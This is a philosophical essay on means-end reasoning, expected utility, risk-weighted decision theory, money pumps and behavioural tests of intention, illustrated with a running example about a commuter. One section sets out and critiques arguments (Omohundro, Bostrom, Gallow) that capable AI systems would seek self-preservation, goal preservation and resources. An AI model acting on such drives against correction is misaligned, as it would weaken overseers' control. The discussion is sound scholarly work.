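They defend the second requirement by arguing that a process which can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. If Nadia would have stayed at home for a thousand pounds, she could also have stayed at home for a sick friend, and if she didn't, that was her own doing. Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobic man makes this hard to accept. The man hasn't left his house in ten years and wouldn't leave it even for his daughter's wedding next door, but he would run out if the house were on fire. His response to the fire doesn't show that he could have gone to the wedding.

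Fischer and Ravizza asked when people are responsible, not which reason they acted for. Nadia may be fully responsive to reasons when she deliberates on most mornings and still board today because of an astrologer. To find out whether she boards because the train arrives at 9:20, we would have to vary the arrival time and see whether her choice changes.

Even this test can give the wrong result. Suppose Nadia's brother checks the timetable every morning and, knowing she trusts astrology, tells her that rail travel is lucky whenever the train will get her there in time. She then boards when the train suits her purpose and stays off when it doesn't, but only her brother is responding to the timetable. Or suppose she boards because of the arrival time, but her friend would have talked her into boarding even if the train had been due at noon. Her choice would have been the same, yet the arrival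 time was her reason. So the dependence has to be in her own thinking, and someone who sees only which trains she catches could wrongly conclude that the arrival time was, or wasn't, her reason.

### Having an aim and having a good reason

When Nadia sees the train doors closing, she runs. She might reach the doors before they shut, or the guard might see her and hold the train. Butterfill argues, using a similar dash for a bus, that a runner may act on one of these considerations without being aware of either as a reason. He calls such actions "information-based but unreflective" and says they occur because they are in fact reasonable ways to achieve a purpose. He distinguishes them from actions people take partly because they find them reasonable.

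He argues that each kind needs its own explanation. In unreflective actions, something is the agent's reason because of the part it plays in how the action normally succeeds. If running for trains has generally worked because guards wait for runners, then Nadia's reason is that the guard may wait, whatever she is thinking at the time. In actions done with an awareness of reasons, the agent's reason is what she takes to justify the action.

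Butterfill's evidence for unreflective purposive action is an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar solution. The experimenters then make it ill, which gives it an aversion to the solution, and keep it away from sugar until it recovers. When they return it to the lever, it presses as hard as a rat that still likes sugar. Once it encounters the solution again, it avoids the solution and stops pressing. Butterfill infers that the rat was trying to get something it didn't yet know it disliked, and so acted purposively without thinking about reasons. The rat could also have kept pressing out of habit, so the inference depends on the experimenters having ruled that out. Butterfill says that they used more controls than he describes, and he allows that someone might still explain the behaviour by learned associations.

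For the other kind of action, Butterfill imagines Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. Tom has a purpose, but he is irrational because he acts against what he sees as the relevant reasons. Butterfill thinks we can't explain this irrationality by looking only at what makes such actions normally succeed. A critic might reply that Tom's knowledge of Ayesha should have stopped him, so something in him malfunctioned. But to explain why this is a failure of *reason*, and not just a fault like a stiff joint, the critic would probably have to mention Tom's own view of what he is doing.

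The rat and a skilled poisoner both respond to what serves their aims, which is enough for acting with a purpose. The poisoner also acts on a motivating reason, since he can say why he bought the bottle. Choosing for a *good* reason takes more. In Schlosser's classification, an agent acts for a good reason if they act on something they take as a reason and it is in fact a good one. But an agent can meet this condition by luck. For example, Nadia might board a train because it arrives at 9:20, which an astrologer has told her is a fortunate time to arrive anywhere. She would give the arrival time as her reason, and it really is a good reason to board. But she would still have boarded if the firm had moved the interview to nine.

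She isn't sensitive to *why* the arrival time matters. Someone who chooses for a good reason would stop treating the arrival time as a reason if it no longer bore on anything worth doing. This condition concerns one reason rather than a person's whole outlook, so Nadia could be insensitive to every moral consideration and still take the train to a decent job for the good reason that it gets her there. She also doesn't have to think about reasons as such, so she could meet the condition even if she dashed for the doors without reflecting.

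### When reasons support more than one choice

Joseph Raz thinks people usually face several options that their reasons support, with none supported more strongly than the rest. For example, taking the train and taking the bus might be equally good overall. He therefore denies that a normal human action is the one the agent thinks the strongest reasons favour. He concludes that reasons alone don't fully explain what people do, and that the will, which he distinguishes from the capacity to respond to reasons, must also play a part, for example through attachments that reason permits but doesn't require.

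Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, accepts that reasons leave options open but denies that this leaves a gap for the will to fill. Raz assumes that a complete explanation of an action must tell us why the agent did that rather than something else. Bridges replies that whether an explanation is complete depends on what someone wants to know, and that nothing about explanation as such fixes where it has to stop. If a woman says that she drove downtown to get a haircut, that may be all her friend wanted to know. If the friend asks why she didn't take the train, she can mention the poor timetable, and further questions may lead them to the mayor's handling of the budget.

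He adds that a reason for one action isn't automatically a reason against the alternatives. Evidence that the train leaves at 8:15 is evidence against its leaving at 8:30, because both can't be true. But Bridges's wish to thank a neighbour is a reason both to bake a cake and to buy a bottle of wine, even if he has time for only one. He bakes the cake because it will do as a thank-you and won't interfere with anything else he cares about, such as a promise not to use up the flour. On this view, that can be enough to justify the cake fully, without comparing it with the wine.

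So Nadia can choose the train for a good reason even if she had an equally good reason to take the bus and can't say why she didn't. But what settles such a choice can matter a great deal. An employer with two equally qualified applicants can hire either of them for a good reason. If she always hires a man over an equally qualified woman, "he was qualified" is still a true answer to why she hired him. But the women she turned down want to know why she hired him rather than them, and his being qualified doesn't explain that.

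## Is maximising expected utility a form of means-end reasoning?

If Nadia's reasons support the train and the bus equally, she can take either for a good reason, but usually her reasons aren't equally balanced. The train is more likely to get her to the interview on time but costs more, so she has to decide how much the extra reliability is worth. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to make such choices. Briggs (2015), in a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes the theory as an account of ideal means-end rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some may think decision theory just is a theory of instrumental rationality.

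A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if the agent performs the action, and add up the results:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(outcome if *A*) × U(outcome)

According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose arriving on time is worth 100 to Nadia and not arriving is worth 0. She measures the fare and inconvenience of each journey on the same scale, and she bears them whether or not she arrives.

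| Option | Chance of arriving on time | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 0.9 | 8 | 90 − 8 = 82 |
| Taxi | 0.99 | 20 | 99 − 20 = 79 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 3 | 60 − 3 = 57 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So she should take the train. The taxi is more reliable, but the extra 0.09 of probability is worth only 9 to her, and the taxi costs 12 more.

The best means also depends on how much she wants the end. If arriving is worth less than 5 to her, she should stay at home, because even the bus would cost more than it was worth. She should take the bus if arriving is worth between 5 and about 17, the train if it is worth between about 17 and about 133, and the taxi if it is worth more.

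### When only one means is left

Now suppose a strike has stopped the trains and buses. The taxi has an expected utility of 99 minus the fare, and staying at home has an expected utility of 0. Nadia should take the taxi if the fare is below 99, and otherwise give up the interview.

The wide-scope norm of means-end coherence permits an agent either to take the means or to give up the end. Expected utility theory also determines which of these the agent should do, by comparing the value of the end with what the agent would lose by taking the means.

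But the calculation contains no intentions. When Nadia "gives up the end" in this model, she just stays at home. Arriving on time is still worth 100 to her, and she would go if the fare fell to 90.

As a result, she can satisfy either norm while violating the other. Suppose the fare is 150. If she stays at home, she maximises expected utility. But if she still intends to be at the interview, and believes that she will get there only if she intends now to take the taxi, she is means-end incoherent. If she does intend to take the taxi, she is means-end coherent, but taking it doesn't maximise expected utility, because its expected utility is −51.

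The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a complaint by Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood that the coherence norm is too narrow, because it applies only to intentions and to means the agent believes are necessary. Expected utility theory covers desires of any strength and means of any reliability, so it is more useful to someone who is still deciding what to pursue and how. The coherence norm better explains what is wrong with someone who has settled on an end and doesn't follow through.

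### Do ends and beliefs settle how much risk to take?

Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, agrees that decision theory is about taking means to ends, but she denies that an agent's ends and beliefs determine which means is best. Two people can value every outcome alike and agree about every probability, yet one may prefer a guarantee of something moderately good while the other prefers a chance of something excellent. According to expected utility theory, the only rational choice is whatever is best on average. Buchak thinks agents may decide for themselves how to weigh a guarantee against a chance of something better.

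In her alternative, an action with a low outcome *L*, a high outcome *H* and a probability *p* of the high one has this value:

value = *L* + *r*(*p*) × (*H* − *L*)

The agent is sure of getting at least *L*. She might also gain *H* − *L*, and *r*(*p*) is the weight she gives to her chance of gaining it. The risk function *r* goes from 0 when *p* is 0 to 1 when *p* is 1, and it never falls as *p* rises. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

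If Nadia takes the train, she ends up with 92 if she arrives on time and −8 if she doesn't. The taxi gives her 80 or −20. If her risk function is *r*(*p*) = *p*², the train scores −8 + 0.81 × 100 = 73, and the taxi scores −20 + 0.9801 × 100, or about 78. She should now take the taxi, although neither her ends nor her beliefs have changed. Two more extreme risk functions represent an agent who looks only at the worst possible outcome of each action and one who looks only at the best:

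| Risk function | Train | Taxi | Bus | Home | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*(*p*) = *p* (expected utility) | 82 | 79 | 57 | 0 | Train |
| *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 73 | 78 | 33 | 0 | Taxi |
| 0 unless *p* = 1 (worst case only) | −8 | −20 | −3 | 0 | Home |
| 1 unless *p* = 0 (best case only) | 92 | 80 | 97 | 0 | Bus |

So each of Nadia's four options is the best one under some attitude to risk.

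Buchak argues that expected utility theory treats two different reasons for being cautious as one. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of getting something. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only if the second $50 is worth less to each of them than the first, which is false of Bob.

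This explanation also has implausible consequences when the stakes are higher. Matthew Rabin proved that if someone's money has diminishing utility, and she would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, then she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse the large one no matter how much they could win.

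An older example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. Buchak's character Maurice prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, because the odds are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. He also prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, because he doesn't want to risk leaving with nothing. Most people share both preferences.

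Suppose that $0 has a utility of 0 for Maurice and $1 million has a utility of 1. If he maximises expected utility, he prefers the 10% chance of $5 million only if $5 million has a utility above 1.1, and the certain million only if that utility is below 1.1. No utility meets both conditions. If he instead has the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*², both preferences make sense as long as $5 million has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99.

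Examples like these show that people violate expected utility theory, but not that they are rational to do so. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences and denies only that it is necessary. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that when an agent departs from the theory, her preferences no longer match her own estimates of what her options are worth. Nadia, for example, would estimate the train at 82 and the taxi at 79, but take the taxi.

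Buchak can reply that the risk function isn't an estimate of anything. In her view it measures how an agent structures the pursuit of her aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. The worry also assumes that the average is the right estimate of what a single action is worth, which is what she disputes. Over thousands of mornings like this one, the train would almost certainly leave Nadia better off than the taxi, but she has only one interview.

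Another way to defend expected utility theory is to redescribe the outcomes. Perhaps it would be worse for Nadia to miss the interview after passing up the safer taxi than to miss it after doing all she could. If it would be more than 30 points worse, the taxi has the higher expected utility and she doesn't need a risk function. This redescription is plausible if she would blame herself. But if we redescribe outcomes whenever someone's preferences don't fit the theory, no preference can count against it.

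### What the representation theorems prove

Defenders of expected utility theory often argue for it indirectly. They propose rules for preferences that look reasonable one by one, and then appeal to a proof that anyone who follows the rules can be described as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known proof in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, which yield outcomes with known probabilities, and it has four axioms:

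- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the probability goes to the same thing in both cases.
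- **Continuity.** If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, there is some lottery between X and Z that she likes exactly as much as Y.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Whether arriving on time is worth 100 or 1,000 to Nadia therefore depends on the scale chosen, but on every scale the difference between arriving on time and not doing so is five times the cost of the taxi.

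Maurice violates Independence. The options in his second choice are the options in his first with an 89% chance of nothing replaced by an 89% chance of $1 million. Since both options change in the same way, Independence implies that his preference between them shouldn't change, but it does.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did not assume known probabilities. He considered preferences among acts, which lead to different outcomes in different states of the world, such as the line being clear or blocked. His axioms also require complete and transitive preferences. His counterpart to Independence, the sure-thing principle, requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what that outcome is.

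Most of Savage's remaining axioms let us infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. Her ranking of outcomes must not depend on the state in which she gets them. Which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. She must prefer some outcome to another, and it must be possible to divide the states finely enough to compare the probabilities of any two events. A last, technical axiom extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes. Savage derived a unique probability function and a utility function from preferences that satisfy all these axioms, and proved that the agent maximises expected utility relative to the two.

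Buchak also has a representation theorem, with weaker axioms. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, we can derive the agent's probabilities, utilities and risk function. So the existence of a representation theorem can't by itself be a reason to prefer expected utility theory to Buchak's. The dispute is about whether rationality requires the stronger axioms.

### Maximising, or choosing as if one were

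None of these theorems has a premise about how an agent reaches her preferences. Pollock stresses that Savage's result, which Frank Ramsey had anticipated in 1926, shows nothing directly about how people think, since they rarely put numbers on their values. Suppose Nadia's brother gives her a card that ranks every option she could face this morning, and she always picks the highest one available. If his ranking satisfies the axioms, her choices do too, even though she hasn't calculated anything.

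Even when an agent does calculate, we can't tell from her choices what she calculates. Someone who always maximised the *cube* of expected utility would choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser does, because cubing numbers doesn't change their order.

It can also be too easy to describe a choice as maximising something. Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that if an agent can care about which act she performs as well as what follows from it, then for any available act there are infinitely many sets of desires that make it the only rational choice. The proof assigns a higher utility to every possible world in which she performs that act. If Nadia spends the morning of her interview repainting the hall, we can describe her as maximising utility by supposing that she most values repainting the hall that morning. The description is informative only if we limit in advance what she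 can care about and then check it against many of her choices.

Whether expected utility theory describes means-end reasoning depends on what utilities are. Buchak distinguishes two views. Realists hold that a utility measures how much the agent values something, which we could in principle find out without looking at her preferences among actions. Constructivists hold that a utility is only a number we derive from those preferences. It may not correspond to anything in the agent's mind, and we can say only that she chooses *as if* she were maximising expected utility. Buchak thinks constructivism is the more popular view among philosophers today.

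On the realist view, Nadia's utilities can explain why she ought to take the train. She values arriving and money to particular degrees, and the train serves these values best, so the explanation goes from ends to means. On the constructivist view, her preference for the train is part of the evidence from which we derive her utilities, so we can't also use those utilities to justify the preference. The theory then requires only that her preferences be consistent with one another.

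A constructivist can still use the theory to give advice. Buchak points out that someone who already has preferences about enough things can use it to work out their other preferences. But this method starts from preferences among options, and Nadia may have no preference between the train and the taxi until she has thought about what each would do for her.

### Can a clever trader punish anyone who breaks the axioms?

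One common argument for the axioms, known as the money pump argument, is that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose Nadia prefers a train ticket to a bus ticket, a bus ticket to a taxi voucher, and a taxi voucher to a train ticket. She starts with a train ticket and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a taxi voucher. She then pays another penny to swap the voucher for a bus ticket, and a third to swap the bus ticket for her original train ticket. She is back where she started but three pence poorer.

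Nadia has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy open to her was better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. Writers on AI safety have often said that there are "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. If this were true, it would be a reason to expect very capable AI systems to maximise expected utility.

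The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. Dominated strategies don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. They do appear in the complete class theorem, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and they rely on assumptions about how agents behave over a series of choices.

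Thornley concentrates on Completeness. Suppose Nadia has offers from a law firm and a research ship and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, a £100 signing bonus from the firm would make her prefer the firm. But the jobs are so different that she still prefers neither, even with the bonus. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and it violates Completeness.

The corresponding money pump starts with Nadia holding the firm's offer with the bonus. She doesn't prefer it to the job on the ship, so she might swap it for that job. She doesn't prefer the ship to the firm's offer *without* the bonus either, so she might then swap again. If she made both swaps, she would end up with a worse offer than the one she began with.

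But her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that she protect herself by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. If she gives up the firm's offer with the bonus, she will then refuse the same offer without it.

He also argues that an agent who knows in advance which choices are coming never has to act against her preferences to follow this policy. Suppose she turns down A and then chooses between B and C, and she prefers B to C. The policy could require her to take C only if she also prefers A to B. Since her strict preferences are transitive, she would then prefer A to C as well. She would have seen that both B and C were worse than A, and she would have kept A.

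One reply to Thornley is that an agent with this policy looks from the outside as if it had complete preferences. That is roughly true within a single series of choices, but not over several. Nadia might refuse the firm's lower offer today because she has turned down the higher one, and accept it another day when she hasn't turned down anything. No utility function defined only over the jobs would produce both choices. Another reply is that "coherence theorem" can be used more loosely, so that it covers the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. But the argument about AI systems depends on the stricter meaning.

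Thornley's objection doesn't help Buchak, because agents who follow her theory have complete preferences, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money pumps that exploit agents who have complete preferences but violate one of the other axioms. Maurice's case shows how an agent who violates Independence can be exploited. Suppose he has the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*² and values $5 million twice as much as $1 million. There is an 89% chance that he gets $1 million. Otherwise, he will choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million.

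Beforehand, the plan to take the certain million is worth 1 to him, and the plan to gamble is worth about 0.99. But if he reaches the choice, the gamble will be worth about 1.65, so he will take it. If he foresees this, he will pay a small fee to have the gamble withdrawn. He ends up with $1 million minus the fee, when he could have had the full $1 million by declining the gamble.

This happens because Maurice assumes that he will do whatever looks best when the time comes. Gallow calls such an agent sophisticated, and contrasts it with a resolute agent, who picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it. A resolute Maurice would plan to take the certain million, take it if he reached the choice, and pay nothing. As with Thornley's policy, what he does later depends on what he decided earlier. Both agents avoid the pump with something like an intention in Bratman's sense, which the expected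 utility calculation leaves out.

### The work that comes before the calculation

Nadia can compare expected utilities only once she has a list of options, with a probability and a cost for each. Finding the options is a large part of means-end reasoning, and the formula doesn't cover it. Suppose a neighbour driving to the city would take her for free, with a 0.97 chance of arriving on time. This option would score 97, higher than all the others, but she can't choose it if it never occurs to her to ask.

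The formula also has nothing that corresponds to a subgoal such as reaching the station. Walking to the station is worth something only because of what Nadia will do there, so she can't evaluate the walk until she has at least part of a plan. Once a planner like STRIPS has produced a plan, an agent can calculate the expected utility of the whole plan.

Calculating also takes time. If ten minutes of comparing fares would cut Nadia's chance of arriving by train from 0.9 to 0.5, she would lose 40 in expected utility to learn that the train is better than the taxi by 3. She could treat "keep thinking" as another option and calculate its expected utility, but that would also take time. This is one reason people adopt partial plans and stop reconsidering them. Maximising expected utility is therefore at most one stage of means-end reasoning, in which an agent compares means she has already found.

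### Do most ends favour the same means?

Some means are useful for many ends. Money and good health would help Nadia whether she wanted to be a lawyer or a sailor. Several writers on AI have argued that we can therefore predict a good deal about what a very capable system would do without knowing its ends.

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and almost all systems will protect those functions from modification. They will also try to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system may copy itself and spread the copies out, so that losing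 one matters less. It will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

Nick Bostrom calls the general claim instrumental convergence. The convergent means he lists are self-preservation, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He holds that these would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

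Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Gallow point out that this contains an inference from what would be useful to an agent to what it is likely to pursue. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take. Similarly, an AI system that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its own mind first, since that would delay the milk. This is an expected utility argument, since a useful thing is worth pursuing only if pursuing it has a higher expected utility than the alternatives.

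Gallow then tests the claim about pursuit directly. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent who always maximises expected utility but whose desires are unknown to us. He represents her desires by assigning a random number to every possible world. Each number has the same expected value, is as likely to be high as low, and is independent of the others. Given any two options in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either.

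When there are three or more options, however, her choices show some biases. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution with the same spread for every world, she is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. The score of an act that is certain to lead to one world is that world's number, which may be very high or very low. The score of an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability is the average of their four numbers, which varies only half as much. The certain act is therefore more likely to have the highest score, and also more likely to have the lowest.

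Sia is also biased towards acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take the first of five prizes now or wait and choose among the other four, with no penalty for waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will wait four times out of five.

For a similar reason, she tends to preserve her desires. Suppose that she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. Keeping her desires lets her get whichever she now prefers. She could keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be the one she most wants, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

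These biases don't match Bostrom's list very well. An agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it can't know what it will choose once it is smarter. And a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, a resolute Sia will probably play, because most of the plans open to her begin with playing. Gallow also warns that one choice can be *more likely* than another without being likely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

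Gallow thinks that goal preservation is the most plausible item on the list. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it still has. This is right about means-end coherence, which Nadia can achieve by dropping the interview. It is less convincing when changing a goal is itself an action. If someone offers her a pill on Monday night that would stop her caring about the job, she has to decide while she still wants it. Taking the pill and staying at home is worth 0 by her present utilities, and keeping her desire and catching the train is worth 82.

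Even an agent that seeks power may not seek all of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can want power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Nate Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is for an act to promote a goal. He considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on fit, and concludes that neither kind supports the dangerous forms of convergence.

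Gallow's argument is weakest in its assumption that desires are random. He draws the strength of Sia's desire for each world separately, so Sia could love a world with a million paperclips and hate one that differs from it by a single paperclip. Few goals that a person would describe or train a system to pursue are like that. Someone who wants paperclips wants more of them in almost any circumstances, and more metal will usually help. Gallow mentions the possibility that training would give a system a desire to do its task, but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. His results count against deriving convergence from instrumental rationality alone, but they leave open how strong convergence would be among the goals that AI systems are likely to have.

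## How can behaviour show what an action was chosen for?

Gallow deliberately leaves Sia's desires unknown, but anyone who wants to predict a real system needs some idea of what it is trying to bring about. Asking often doesn't help, because a rat can't answer, the Chancellor would lie, and a language model's explanation of its own output may be wrong.

A single action doesn't show what it was chosen for either. If Nadia boards the 8:15, she may be going to the interview, or she may want to talk to the old friend she has seen through the window. To find out, we could change the value of an outcome, for example by telling her that the firm has already filled the job. Or we could guarantee the outcome, for example by having the panel offer to interview her at home. If she still boards, something other than the interview was enough to get her onto the train. If she goes home, the interview was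 at least part of her reason. Both tests work only if she hears the news before she chooses and it changes nothing else that matters to her.

### Rats and food they no longer want

Psychologists call the first method outcome devaluation. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. They gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed less than the others.

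Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No food arrived during the test, so the rats couldn't learn there that pressing the lever now led to something nasty. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with what they later learned about the food.

Unlike Adams and Dickinson's rats, Butterfill's rat kept pressing until it encountered the sugar solution again. This is probably because Adams and Dickinson paired the food with illness several times, so their rats had already tasted it again and found that they disliked it.

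Longer training can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that devaluation reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. The rats with more training seem to have pressed out of habit.

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two conditions for explaining an animal's action by a belief and a desire. The action must depend on whether it produces the outcome, which is evidence of an instrumental belief, and on how much the animal currently values the outcome, which is evidence of a desire. An overtrained rat fails the second condition, but you couldn't tell this just by watching it earn pellets. Meeting both conditions suggests that a rat presses the lever for the food, but doesn't show that it is aware of the food as a reason, which is the further step Butterfill describes.

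### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the second method into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he could have the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, though he knows he will, because he would still want the fire if the car were doomed anyway.

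The definition is about what an agent aims to achieve by acting, not plans for the future of the kind Bratman describes. It covers means as well as ends. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Nadia intends to get a ticket, because she wouldn't queue if her brother had already given her one.

To make this exact, Ward and colleagues use structural causal influence models, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. Decision variables stand for the agent's choices, utility variables for how good the results are for the agent, and chance variables for everything else. Background factors supply the randomness, and a setting is one complete way those factors could turn out.

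Suppose an agent follows policy *a*, its rule for choosing, in a certain setting. It intends to cause an outcome if there is an alternative policy *b*, a set of variables *Y* that includes the outcome, and a set of settings *W* that includes the actual one, such that:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with *Y* held in the settings *W* at the values it would have had under *a*).
2. The inequality no longer holds if we remove anything from *Y* or from *W*.

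The second condition is called minimality, and it keeps out side effects and lucky coincidences.

We can represent Nadia's 0.9 chance of arriving on time by train as ten equally likely mornings, on nine of which the train is punctual. On the earlier figures, arriving is worth 100 to her, taking the train has an expected utility of 82, and staying at home has an expected utility of 0. If we guarantee that she is at the interview on those nine mornings even if she stays at home, staying at home is worth 90, which is more than 82, so the first condition holds. If we guarantee it on only eight mornings, staying at home is worth 80, which is less than 82. The guarantee must therefore cover all nine mornings, and on each of them Nadia intends to be at the interview.

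On the tenth morning she takes the train and arrives late. Staying at home would be worth no more to her if she were late whatever she did, so minimality excludes that morning, and she doesn't intend to be late. She also takes the last seat, so a man has to stand. Staying at home would still be worth 0 to her if he had to stand whatever she did, so minimality excludes this outcome too, and she doesn't intend to make him stand.

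Whether she intentionally causes her arrival can depend on which alternatives we compare. Suppose the only alternative is the bus, which costs 3 and is punctual on six of the same nine mornings. We then need to guarantee her arrival only on the other three, which raises the value of the bus from 57 to 87. On a morning when both are punctual, she doesn't intentionally cause her arrival by taking the train *rather than the bus*. If staying at home is also an alternative, she does intentionally cause her arrival by taking the train, because the definition requires only one alternative that meets the conditions.

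An agent can also act for several reasons, none of which is enough on its own. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, and that she would keep her money if donating brought only one of these benefits. Suppose each benefit is worth 6 to her and the donation costs 10, so donating is worth 8 overall. If we guarantee her one benefit even if she keeps her money, keeping it is worth only 6, so she still donates. If we guarantee any two, keeping it is worth 12, so she doesn't donate. Each benefit belongs to a pair that changes her choice when guaranteed, and the pair wouldn't do so without it, so she intends all three. She also gets a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her. Any guaranteed set that includes the newsletter would have the same effect without it, so she doesn't intend to get it.

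### What the definition improves on

An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner also compared an agent's choice with an alternative under which the effects of that choice were guaranteed. As Ward and colleagues explain, the definition first picks out the *variables* the agent intends to influence, such as whether a patient lives. The agent then intends a value of that variable if the value is possible under its policy and no other possible value is better for the agent.

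The earlier definition can pick out the wrong outcome. Suppose a recommendation algorithm shows a person addictive videos to maximise the time they spend watching. Sometimes the person falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm even more viewing time. Because this is the best result it can get, the definition implies that the algorithm intends the person to "watch" by falling asleep, which it can't influence. The definition also implies that the algorithm doesn't intend the person to watch because of the videos, even though it chose the videos for that purpose.

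The newer definition reverses these results. If the viewing that the videos cause were guaranteed anyway, other videos would be just as good for the algorithm. The viewing during sleep would happen under any policy, so minimality excludes it. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends to cause an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world. This also gives the right result for Chisholm's nephew, who runs over a man without knowing that the man is his uncle, though it doesn't explain what makes a causal chain deviant in general.

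### From preferences to behaviour

The definition uses the agent's own utilities and beliefs, which an observer usually can't see. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent adopts a different policy, instead of comparing expected utilities. The outcome counts as intended if the policy changes and would not have changed had we guaranteed anything less.

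They prove that the two versions agree if the agent meets two assumptions:

- It is robustly optimal, which means that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every change we could make to its environment.
- It follows its actual policy instead of the alternative only when its actual policy is strictly better.

The first assumption is that the agent knows about each change and understands its effects. If the panel's offer to visit Nadia goes to an old email address, she will still catch the train, and we might wrongly conclude that she wasn't going for the interview. The second assumption deals with ties. If going and staying were equally good once the panel had offered to come, she might go anyway, and the test would miss her intention.

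The theorem also assumes that the observer and the agent share a model of the environment. The test's results are therefore easier to interpret for an ideal agent than for Nadia, who is sometimes incoherent. The behavioural version by itself applies to any system, however simple, that changes what it does when we fix an outcome.

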